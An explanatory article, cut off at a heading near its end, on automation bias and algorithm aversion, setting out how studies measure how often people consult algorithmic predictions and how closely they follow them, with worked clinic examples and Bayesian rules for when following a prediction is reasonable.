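# Automation bias in the use of algorithmic predictions: how often people use a system and how closely they follow it

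## Automation bias and the two quantities behind it

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated system to follow its output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. The output, called a recommendation here, may be a prediction, a risk score, an alert, a label or a proposed answer. Psychologists described automation bias in the 1990s, mostly in airline cockpits, and concern about it has since spread to medicine, law and public administration. How much harm it does in a given workplace depends on how often people consult the system and how closely they then follow it.

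Suppose a city hospital and a county hospital install the same diagnostic program. Each hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, and the program gets 100 of them wrong. Doctors at the city hospital open the program for only 300 patients, but they nearly always follow its suggestion. They see 30 wrong diagnoses and adopt 27. At the county hospital, the program's diagnosis appears on the screen for every patient, but the doctors are more sceptical. They see all 100 wrong diagnoses, reject 73 and adopt 27. If the doctors would have diagnosed those patients correctly without the program, it causes 27 errors a month at each hospital.

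An administrator who saw only that figure would wrongly treat the two hospitals alike. If the city hospital set the program to open automatically and its doctors kept following it as closely, errors would rise from 27 to 90. The county hospital would not see this increase, because its doctors already see all of the program's diagnoses. But they overrule the program so often that they probably reject some correct diagnoses too, and a count of the errors the program causes would not include those mistakes.

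The usage rate, written *p*, is the share of decisions in which a person consults the system or sees its output. It is 0.3 at the city hospital and 1 at the county hospital. Adherence, written *a*, is the probability that a person who has consulted the system adopts a recommendation they would not have reached alone. For the wrong diagnoses, it is 0.9 at the city hospital and 0.27 at the county hospital. If a doctor has already settled on pneumonia when she reads "pneumonia" on the screen, her agreement does not count as adherence, because the program did not change her diagnosis.

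### Commission and omission errors

The term "automation bias" comes from work by Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They were interested in flight computers that plan routes and diagnose faults as well as fly the plane. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) defines automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot uses a heuristic, or rule of thumb, when he takes the absence of a warning light as proof that the engine is fine and doesn't read the gauges.

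Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, and a simulated flight task described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, illustrates both. Students watched a set of gauges, along with an automated monitor that prompted them to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. A student who presses the button because of a false prompt, when the gauge is in its normal range, makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error occurs when a student misses a gauge in the red because the monitor gave no prompt. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges were always accurate and the monitor was not, so they had no reason to trust the monitor over the gauges.

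Skitka counts it as a commission error when people follow a system's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Both cases require other information to be available, so a technician who acts on a false alarm with no gauge to consult has made a mistake but not a commission error. Skitka also separates people who never look at the other information from people who look and discount it. The difference matters for any remedy, since a reminder to check does little for someone who has already checked.

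Omission errors are harder to attribute to automation bias than commission errors. People can follow a bad directive only if a system issues one, but they often overlook gauges even without automation. A missed gauge is evidence of automation bias only if people miss more of them with the monitor than without it, so Skitka's group ran the task with and without the monitor in an experiment published in 1999.

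Because the failure is in not checking, checking is worth measuring directly. Mosier and colleagues did this in two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Participants who reported feeling accountable for how they dealt with the automation verified it more often and made fewer automation-related errors. The difference may partly come from other traits of people who tend to feel accountable.

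Researchers have not been entirely consistent about whether "automation bias" means the errors or the disposition behind them. In a later study with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues again used the term for omission and commission errors. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, Romeo and Conti (2025) use it for the disposition to favour automated recommendations over one's own judgment even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. They also treat it as interchangeable with automation complacency, which is slack monitoring of a system that people presume to be working, though they acknowledge that some researchers distinguish the two.

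The two definitions differ on a radiographer who never checks a program that happens to be right all month. On the 1996 definition, she has shown no automation bias because she has made no errors. On the other, she may already have the bias, even though the program has not yet made a mistake. Drawing on earlier reviews, Romeo and Conti add that people trust a more accurate system more and examine its output less critically. Heavy mental load and output that is hard to verify also reduce scrutiny. Improving a system's accuracy can therefore make people more likely to follow its remaining errors.

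### Algorithm aversion

People can also rely on algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. They give the example of a driver stuck in traffic. If he leaves his usual route on a hunch and gets to work twenty minutes late, he thinks little of it. If his GPS had sent him that way, he might well be reluctant to use it again.

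They tested the idea in five studies. In one of them, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school and predicted how well real students had done. Before the paid forecasts, some participants watched the model make fifteen forecasts and saw how each turned out, some made fifteen of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the student's actual result. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster.

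Participants made one choice for all ten forecasts, so they could not accept the model's figure for one student and overrule it for the next. The result is therefore evidence about usage, meaning whether people adopt a model at all. It does not show how closely the same people would have followed the model case by case.

Algorithm aversion can take the form of low use or of low adherence, as when someone reads a good recommendation and rejects it. The term applies only when the recommendation would have improved the decision, so it doesn't cover a doctor who leaves the program closed for an obvious sprain.

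### Misuse, disuse, compliance and reliance

Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, had its own terms for much of this, which Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. *Use* is an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and *disuse* is neglecting or under-using it. *Abuse* is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse among operators.

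As an example of misuse, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, observe that research had found that operators often misuse and disuse automation.

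Misuse and disuse can each involve either usage or adherence. In the ship and paper mill examples, misuse is adherence that is too high and disuse is usage that is too low, but disuse can also be low adherence. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. A worker who is sick of them may switch the alarm off, which lowers usage, or leave it on and ignore it, which lowers adherence. Misuse can also be usage that is too high, as when a person over-relies on a tool by using it for cases it was never built to handle.

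False alarms often come from neglect of the base rate, meaning how common the fault is. Suppose a warning system catches 95 of every 100 faults and sounds wrongly in 5 of every 100 normal checks. If one check in a thousand involves a fault, only about one alarm in fifty is real. An operator who stops responding to the alarms meets the textbook definition of disuse but may still be acting sensibly.

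People respond to an alarm's silence as well as to its sound. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) calls acting when the alarm sounds *compliance* and holding off while it is silent *reliance*. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors. Meyer had found the distinction in an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students kept responding to invalid warnings until the end.

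In principle, how readily someone complies with an alarm should depend on how often alarms are correct, and how far someone relies on silence should depend on how often silence means safety, so the two should vary independently. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012). Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and judged whether each grid contained a 3. In the aided rounds, a cue appeared before each image, red for "threat" or green for "no threat". The experimenters varied the accuracy of one colour between 75% and 95% and held the other at 90%.

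The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how far students followed the red ones, but false alarms from the red cues apparently reduced reliance on the green ones. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students showed no sign of relying on the green cues, although those were right 90% of the time. With fifteen students per group, the null result for compliance is not strong evidence, but the asymmetry agrees with earlier experiments that the paper cites.

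Students in the same experiment showed algorithm aversion without avoiding the system, since every student saw every cue in the aided rounds. In all four groups, students who had both the image and the cue distinguished threats from non-threats less well than they would have by always following the cue.

Compliance and reliance are therefore both forms of adherence, to an alarm and to its absence respectively, and neither concerns usage. Many authors, including Romeo and Conti, use "reliance" much more broadly than Meyer does, to mean any dependence on a system.

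### Two senses of the term

Software researchers use "automation bias" with a different meaning. The computer scientist Anton Khritankov studies feedback loops, in which decisions that people make with a model's help become data for retraining the model. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) gives the example of a website that estimates house prices. If buyers and sellers settle on prices near the estimate, the next version of the model learns partly from the previous version's output. The strength of this effect depends on two parameters, *p* for usage and *s* for how far prices stray from the estimates among people who go by them. A smaller *s* means closer adherence. Khritankov suggests treating *p* above 0.5 together with *s* below 1.0 as a sign that a loop is possible. *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning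 systems* (Khritankov, 2023) describes this as decomposing automation bias into usage and adherence.

Splitting automation bias into how often people use a system and how closely they follow it does not require anyone to neglect evidence or the predictions to be wrong. A seller who prices her house at exactly the estimate, because the estimate is excellent and she knows nothing better, adds to automation bias as Khritankov uses the term, but she would not be biased by Mosier and Skitka's definition. A doctor who opens a diagnostic program once a month and follows it even when an X-ray plainly contradicts it clearly meets the psychologists' definition, but such rare use would have little effect in a model of feedback loops.

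Khritankov's *p* does not quite match the usage rate either. In the 2021 model, a person either ignores the estimate or relies on it, so the model classifies someone who reads the estimate carefully and rejects it the same way as someone who never visited the site. It would classify the county hospital's sceptical doctors as people who mostly do not use the program.

From here on, "automation bias" has the psychologists' meaning, which requires that someone neglected contrary evidence. Any use in the feedback-model sense is labeled.

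### Which quantity each kind of study measures

Few research designs measure both usage and adherence. An experimenter who shows everyone the advice fixes usage at 100%, and so can't learn who would have looked for it. An agency's files may record every decision that matched a score, but not what the official would have decided without it.

| Kind of study | Usage | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models of retraining | Assumed by the modeller | Assumed by the modeller |
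| Laboratory experiments in which everyone sees the advice | Fixed at 100% | Observed, most directly when people record a judgment before they see the advice |
| Experiments with doctors | Usually fixed at 100% | Observed, on test cases |
| Experiments with optional consultation | Observed | Observed among those who consult |
| Records of deployed systems | Observed if the system logs each consultation | Usually missed; the files show agreement and overrides |
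| Trials of deployed systems | Observed only if logged | Blended with usage in the overall effect of offering the system |
| Studies of courts | Often unclear, since a score in the file may go unread | Inferred by comparing decisions with and without the score |

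## How adherence and usage are measured

Adherence is hard to measure because it depends on what the same person would have decided in the same case without the system, which nobody can observe once the person has seen a recommendation. Some measures avoid this problem by comparing only the final decision with the recommendation. Others use an answer the person wrote down before seeing the recommendation as a stand-in for the unobserved decision. The two approaches can give very different results for the same behaviour.

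### A worked example

Suppose the doctors at a clinic must decide whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows a fracture. They write down a first answer for each one, open a diagnostic program for 600 of them, and then give a final answer. The program is correct on 540 of the 600 and wrong on the other 60.

| First answer | Program's answer | Final answer | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 400 |
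| Wrong | Right | Right | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

The question has only two possible answers, so when a doctor and the program are both wrong, they agree. The doctors' first answers therefore match the program's in 420 cases and differ in 180. In this simplified example, no doctor changes a first answer that matches the program's.

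Researchers could describe these 600 cases with any of the following measures.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the program ÷ all consulted cases | Program's and final answers | 530/600 = 88% |
| Override rate | Final answers that differ from the program ÷ all consulted cases | Program's and final answers | 70/600 = 12% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the program's answer ÷ first answers that conflicted with it | First, program's and final answers | 110/180 = 61% |
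| Acceptance of wrong advice | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | Program's, final and correct answers | 30/60 = 50% |
| Harmful switching | Right first answers changed to match wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | All four answers | 10/40 = 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected to match right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | All four answers | 100/140 = 71% |
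| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | All four answers | 30/40 = 75% |

### Agreement and overrides

The agreement rate needs the least data, since any agency that stores both the recommendation and the final decision can calculate it. The usual error is to assume that the recommendation influenced every decision that matches it. At the clinic, 420 of the 530 matching answers already matched before the doctors opened the program.

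Coincidental agreement is especially common when most cases have the same answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI tool. The tool flagged 11% of the findings as present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have agreed with it 89% of the time. Eight of the radiologists recorded provisional diagnoses before they saw the tool's output. Their final diagnoses also agreed with the tool 89% of the time, but they had revised only about 5% of the provisional diagnoses that conflicted with it.

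The override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, and it has the same weakness. A low figure may mean that staff defer to the system, or that their own judgments rarely differ from its. It also counts good and bad overrides together. Of the clinic's 70 overrides, 30 rejected a wrong answer and 40 rejected a right one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports overrides of wrong advice separately, as "corrective overriding".

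### The switch fraction

The switch fraction counts only cases in which the person's initial answer differed from the system's, so it is the closest of these measures to adherence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance the same way, as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

Published switch fractions do not all use the same denominator. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides by the cases of initial disagreement, as the table above does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes the measure as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Taken literally, that means dividing by all decisions, which would make the clinic's figure 110 out of 600, or 18%, instead of 61%.

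A switch fraction also depends on how often the system is wrong. The clinic's doctors switched in 61% of conflicts overall, but in 71% of those with right advice and 25% of those with wrong advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common in these conflicts, the switch fraction would fall to 48% with no change in how the doctors responded to each kind.

Experimenters often change the mix of correct and incorrect predictions, because a good system makes too few errors to study. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a model that could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 86% of the time, but picked 16 reviews for each participant so that the model was wrong on half of them. A pooled switch fraction from such an experiment would be a poor estimate of the fraction for the same model in ordinary use.

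### Right advice and wrong advice

Acceptance of wrong advice measures automation bias only indirectly, because it includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. The clinic's doctors accepted 30 wrong answers from the program, but they had already given 20 of those answers on their own.

Thirteen of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measure over-reliance. In the review's "traditional view", people over-rely when they end up with the system's wrong answer, whatever they answered first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only those cases in which the first answer differed from the system's. The clinic's over-reliance is 50% by the traditional definition and 25% by the narrower one.

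Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures, relative AI reliance (following right advice) and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice). Both run from 0 to 1 and exclude cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. Neither measure is very informative without the other. In their control group, who saw the AI's verdict on each hotel review without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%.

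In a yes-or-no task, 71.9% self-reliance means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who ignored the AI at random in seven cases out of ten would score about the same.

Harmful switching is the complement of relative self-reliance in a yes-or-no task, and its rate depends heavily on the denominator. The clinic's doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in ten cases. That is 25% of the cases in which they were right at first and then received wrong advice, a rate that measures how they respond to a wrong recommendation. The same ten are 1% of all 1,000 cases, which measures how much damage the switching does at the clinic.

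The choice of denominator can make measures of automation bias misleading. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 pictures of eardrums, first without help and then with invented AI suggestions. In 322 cases, a participant made a correct first diagnosis and then saw a wrong suggestion. The second diagnosis was wrong in 174 of these cases, which is 54% of the 322 but 3% of all 5,439 diagnoses.

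In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They report an automation bias rate of 7%, calculated as a share of all AI-assisted estimates, so it is not directly comparable with the 54%, which has a different denominator. It is more than double the eardrum study's rate of 3% when both are calculated this way.

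When a question has more than two possible answers, someone who changes from a right answer to a wrong one has not necessarily followed the advice. The eardrum study had three possible diagnoses, so some of the 174 changes may have been to a wrong diagnosis that the AI had not suggested.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

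weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

The weight of advice can fall outside the range of 0 to 1. If someone first estimates 40%, receives advice of 60% and ends at 80%, the weight is 2. If she ends at 20%, it is −1. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers often clip such values to 1 and 0, which can hide how strongly people reacted. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded. If the two are very close, small movements produce large weights. For example, moving from 59% to 61% after advice of 60% also gives a weight of 2.

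Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that divides the distance a person's estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final estimate and the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. A pathologist who lowers her estimate from 40% to 20% after the AI advises 60% scores one third, as if she had partly followed the advice.

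They also fitted a regression that treats the final estimate as a weighted mixture of the first estimate and the advice. This avoids the division, but the two weights are hard to separate when the person's and the AI's estimates are based on the same evidence and tend to be similar.

The average weight people give to advice can hide differences between them. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from one in which three in ten people adopt it outright and the rest ignore it. If the advice were badly wrong, everyone in the first group would make a moderate error, while three in ten people in the second would make a very large one.

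Some experiments measure the distance between a person's choice and the recommendation without asking for a first estimate. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) describes an oil-drilling game in which players chose a square on a map after seeing a recommended square. The experimenters interpreted a short distance between the two as greater reliance. As with the agreement rate, a player who would have chosen a nearby square anyway appears to rely on the system.

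### Asking for a first answer

The switch fraction and the weight of advice both require a two-step design, in which the participant makes a first judgment, receives the advice and then makes a final judgment. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits it to 1995 work by Sniezek and Buckley. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use two or more steps.

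The drawback is that writing down an answer first may change how people treat the advice. It gives them something to compare the advice with, but they may also feel committed to what they wrote.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this by randomly assigning student teachers to judge classroom scenarios either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Those who judged first fully copied misleading recommendations 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the recommendation first. There was no clear difference when the recommendations were good. The veterinary radiologists who saw the tool's flags from the start also confirmed more of the flagged findings (71%) than those who had to commit to a judgment first (65%).

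Seeing advice first can also make people follow it less closely. In five studies reported in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who saw advice before forming an estimate adjusted away from it, and gave fewer estimates close to it than people who had estimated first. *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, adds that people who estimated first were less influenced by bad advice. Estimating first may therefore make people more receptive to sensible advice and less receptive to poor advice. A switch fraction from a two-step experiment may not carry over to a workplace where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

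People also change their minds for no particular reason. In the eardrum study, the AI's suggestion matched a participant's correct first diagnosis in 3,132 cases, and in 284 of them (9%) the participant switched to a wrong diagnosis. So some of the 174 diagnoses that changed from right to wrong after a wrong suggestion would probably have changed without it.

The risk is greater when more time passes between the two judgments. In the tumour cell study, the gap was two weeks, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. A pathologist who estimated 26% the first time and 24% the second would have crossed the threshold, perhaps without any influence from the AI.

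Researchers can estimate this background rate by having some people answer twice without any advice. Yan included a group that answered, reread the scenario and answered again. But the group that answered first and then saw a recommendation was not given the same prompt to reread, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of the advice.

### Comparing groups instead

Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by randomly giving some people the recommendation and others no help. The group without help shows how often people reach the system's answer on their own. If *m₀* is the share of matching answers without the system and *m₁* the share with it, then

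adherence = (*m₁* − *m₀*) ÷ (1 − *m₀*)

The numerator is the increase in agreement that the recommendation produces, and the denominator is the share of cases in which people would disagree with the recommendation without seeing it. Suppose the clinic's 600 X-rays went to two similar groups of doctors, and only one group saw the program's recommendations. The unaided group matches the program 70% of the time, and the aided group 88.3%. Dividing the 18.3-point increase by the 30% of cases in which the unaided group disagrees gives 61%, the same as the switch fraction.

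The method does not disturb the aided group's normal routine, but it yields only an average and cannot identify which decisions the system changed. It also assumes that nobody moves away from an answer because the system gave it. If some people do, they offset others who follow the system, and the method underestimates adherence.

### Measuring usage

Measuring usage requires no counterfactual, but software logs capture it imperfectly. They record actions such as signing in and clicking, which people can do without taking in a recommendation.

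The usage rate is the share of decisions for which people use the system, not the share of people who log in. Suppose ten doctors each see 100 patients in a week, and nine of the doctors log in to a diagnostic program. A manager may report 90% adoption, but if those nine doctors each open the program for ten patients, the usage rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%.

Counting how often doctors open the program is a better measure, provided that the log links each opening to a particular decision. The count still includes a doctor who opens the program by accident and closes it without reading the result, and it misses one who hears the result from a colleague. The log also needs to record the times of the opening and the decision, because a doctor who opens the program only after signing off a diagnosis has not used it for that decision.

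Time on screen can help distinguish a glance from a careful reading, but researchers have to choose the cut-offs. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that a radiologist who spent more than 15 minutes on one image had taken a break, so they dropped about 3% of their observations. They report that other limits would not have changed their findings. For the radiologists who saw the X-ray and the AI's output together, the timing could not show how much attention each received.

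Experiments that show everyone the recommendation can't ensure that everyone reads it. People who would not have opened the program themselves may overlook the recommendation, and the study will record this as low adherence instead of low usage. Guo and colleagues set this problem aside in their framework by assuming that the person consults the AI before deciding.

Self-reports are easy to collect but correspond only loosely to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the oil-drilling game, players adjusted their choices to the system's accuracy more than they adjusted their stated acceptance of it.

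Failing to record usage also distorts measures of adherence. Suppose the clinic kept no log and calculated agreement over all 1,000 X-rays. If the doctors' answers matched the program's in 70% of the 400 cases where they never opened it, overall agreement would be 81%. That figure would include 280 matches on X-rays where no doctor had seen the program's answer.

### Combining usage and adherence

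Take all the cases in which a person, left alone, would decide differently from the system. The system's influence is the share of those cases that end with its answer because the person consulted it. If people are no more likely to adopt a recommendation where they are more likely to consult, then

influence = *p* × *a*

At the clinic, this is 0.6 × 0.61, or about 37%, assuming the doctors' answers would differ from the program's as often on the unopened X-rays as on the opened ones. Their answers differ in 30% of cases, so the program changes about 11% of all decisions, which matches the 110 changed answers.

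The simple product is wrong when usage and adherence go together. People who like a system may both open it more often and follow it more closely. The general formula adds their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

average influence = average *p* × average *a* + covariance of *p* and *a*

Suppose a workplace has two groups of equal size. Members of the first consult the system in 20% of cases and adopt 30% of the conflicting recommendations they see. Members of the second consult it in 80% of cases and adopt 90%. Average usage is 50% and average adherence is 60%, so multiplying the averages gives 30%. The actual influence is 6% in the first group and 72% in the second, for an average of 39%. The difference of nine percentage points is the covariance between usage and adherence.

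Whether the correction is needed depends on the source of the adherence figure. A laboratory experiment that showed everyone the advice would give the average of 60%, and multiplying that by the workplace's 50% usage rate would understate influence by almost a quarter. The workplace's own logs would give 78%. For every 100 potential conflicts in each group, the light users consult the system 20 times and adopt 6 recommendations, while the heavy users consult it 80 times and adopt 72, for a total of 78 adoptions in 100 consultations. Multiplying 78% by the usage rate gives the correct 39%, because the heavy users already count for more in the logs.

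Usage and adherence can also vary together within one person's work. A doctor who opens the program mainly for puzzling X-rays, and follows it more readily on those, will show higher adherence in the logs than in an experiment that displays it for every X-ray. The covariance can also be negative, for instance if people must use a system most often in the cases where they trust it least.

### The effect of access

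A trial often compares people who were offered a system with people who were not, whether or not those with the offer used it. The difference in their results is the effect of access. To see how it relates to usage, divide the cases of the people with access into those in which they consult the system and those in which they don't. Consulted cases make up a share *p*, and the system changes the outcome in them by some average amount *e*. If an unused system changes nothing, the remaining share, 1 − *p*, contributes zero. So

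effect of access = *p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *e*

At the clinic, the doctors correct 100 wrong answers and change 10 from right to wrong, a net gain of 90. This raises accuracy by 15 percentage points over the 600 consulted X-rays and by 9 points (0.6 × 15) over all 1,000. A researcher who knows the effect of access and the usage rate can divide the effect by the rate to find *e*. The result applies only to the cases in which people chose to consult the system, so the clinic could not assume that opening the program for the other 400 X-rays would also add 15 points.

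*e* does not measure adherence either, because it is zero both when people ignore a system and when they follow it closely but its good and bad recommendations cancel out. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. They needed further analysis to trace this to how the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information.

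Alarms can affect care even when they are silent, which violates the assumption that an unused system changes nothing. Suppose a monitor tracks 1,000 patients and sounds for 50 of them. The alarms help nurses catch 10 emergencies they would have missed. But nurses also rely on the monitor's silence, so they check the other 950 patients less often and miss 4 emergencies they would otherwise have caught. The effect of access is 6 more emergencies caught per 1,000 patients. If only the 50 alarms are logged as usage, dividing this effect by the 5% usage rate gives a gain of 12 per 100 alarms. The true gain is 20 per 100, because the 4 omission errors occurred among patients with no logged usage.

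Experts may also respond to a missing flag. Of the 70 diagnoses that the radiologists in Fogliato's study revised after seeing the AI's output, 18 were findings they had marked as present but the tool had not flagged. The radiologists could also see the tool's probability for each finding, so the missing flag may not have been the only reason for these revisions. When users can learn something from the absence of a flag, the usage rate should count every case the system monitors. In the hospital example, usage is then 100%, and the average effect, including the missed emergencies, is 6 per 1,000.

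## When following a prediction is reasonable

A doctor may do best by always following a diagnostic program, even though she then accepts every wrong diagnosis it gives. Suppose the program gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses right, she gets 700 right on her own, and she can't tell from a case which of them to believe. If she always follows the program, she gets 900 right. She also accepts all 100 of its errors, so a researcher who measured only her response to wrong advice would give her the worst possible score.

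She could improve that score by following the program less, but her diagnoses would get worse. If her errors are unrelated to the program's, she and the program disagree in 340 cases. If she kept her own answer in a random half of those, she would get 800 diagnoses right in total. She would still have reduced her over-reliance by what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view.

Following the program only as often as it is right would not help the doctor either. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe a widely accepted standard by which an expert should rely on an 80% accurate system in about 80% of cases. They object that the expert also needs to know which cases those are. To meet the standard with a program that is 90% accurate, the doctor would have to reject its answer in 100 of the 1,000 cases.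 If she picked those 100 at random from the cases where she disagreed with it, she would get about 840 diagnoses right, 60 fewer than if she always followed it.

### Which answer to believe

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the system is right when the two disagree. Let *q* be the system's accuracy and *h* the person's. For a yes-or-no question with independent errors,

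chance that the system is right = *q*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)*h*]

If a 90% accurate system and a 70% accurate person make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, the system is right in 79% of their disagreements (0.27 ÷ 0.34). If the person is 95% accurate, the system is right in 32% of them (0.045 ÷ 0.14), and she should keep her own answer. Someone who knows only the two accuracies should always follow the more accurate source.

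People are usually surer of some answers than others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an economic model of workers who receive AI recommendations, derives a rule that a worker should switch to the AI's answer when their confidence in their own is below the AI's accuracy. Under this rule, a doctor who is 98% sure of an obvious break should overrule a program that is 90% accurate, and one who is 60% sure should follow it. The rule works only if the doctor's confidence is accurate, meaning, for example, that she is right in 60% of the cases where she feels 60% sure.

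Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, distinguish between people's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general willingness to accept advice. In their model, being more willing to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if the person judges advice poorly. They also reanalysed ten experimental datasets. When participants disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. By those averages, participants got about 18 of the disagreements right, and would have got about 21 right by always adopting the AI's answer.

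### Correlated errors, unequal costs and private evidence

A program's errors are often correlated with a doctor's, because an X-ray that is hard for one may be hard for the other. On a yes-or-no question, this correlation cannot change which of them is right more often when they disagree. If the program gets 200 more cases right than the doctor, the whole difference comes from cases where they disagree, because when they agree they are both right or both wrong. If the doctor is also wrong in every case where the program is wrong, they disagree in only 200 cases, and the program is right in all of them.

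Agreement is less reassuring when errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, a diagnosis that she and the program both reach is right 95% of the time. If the program's errors all fall on cases she also gets wrong, the figure drops to 87.5%. People may overlook this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) note that the model that best described Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists assumed they ignored such dependence. Under that model, the radiologists also appeared to give the AI's predictions too little weight.

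When one mistake does more harm than another, it can be right to act on the less likely answer. Suppose half of the X-rays show a fracture, and the doctor reads 70% of both broken and healthy bones correctly, while the program reads 90% of each correctly and errs independently of her. If she sees a fracture and the program does not, there is a 21% chance that the bone is broken. If missing a fracture does ten times as much harm as treating a healthy bone, she should treat whenever that chance is above about 9%. She should therefore overrule the program here, even though she is probably wrong. Compared with always following the program, treating whenever either of them reports a fracture lowers the number of correct decisions from 900 to 800 per 1,000, but it also reduces missed fractures from 50 to 15.

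The case for overruling is also stronger when the person has information that the system lacks. For example, a doctor may learn something by pressing on a patient's wrist that a program can't get from the X-ray. Her 70% accuracy is an average, and with patients she has examined by hand she may do much better than that, and better than the program.

All of this assumes that she knows how accurate the system is. Kovach and colleagues point out that if she doesn't, there is no single correct Bayesian response to its advice. In their experiment, 377 people estimated the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation and revised their estimate. For a system known to be 90% accurate, Bayes' rule would move a person from 50% to 90%, but a person who started at 2% would move only to about 16%. Participants instead moved further, on average, when the advice contradicted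 a near-certain belief than when they had been unsure. Those who were told the system's accuracy showed the same pattern, so not knowing it is probably not the whole explanation.

### The rational benchmark

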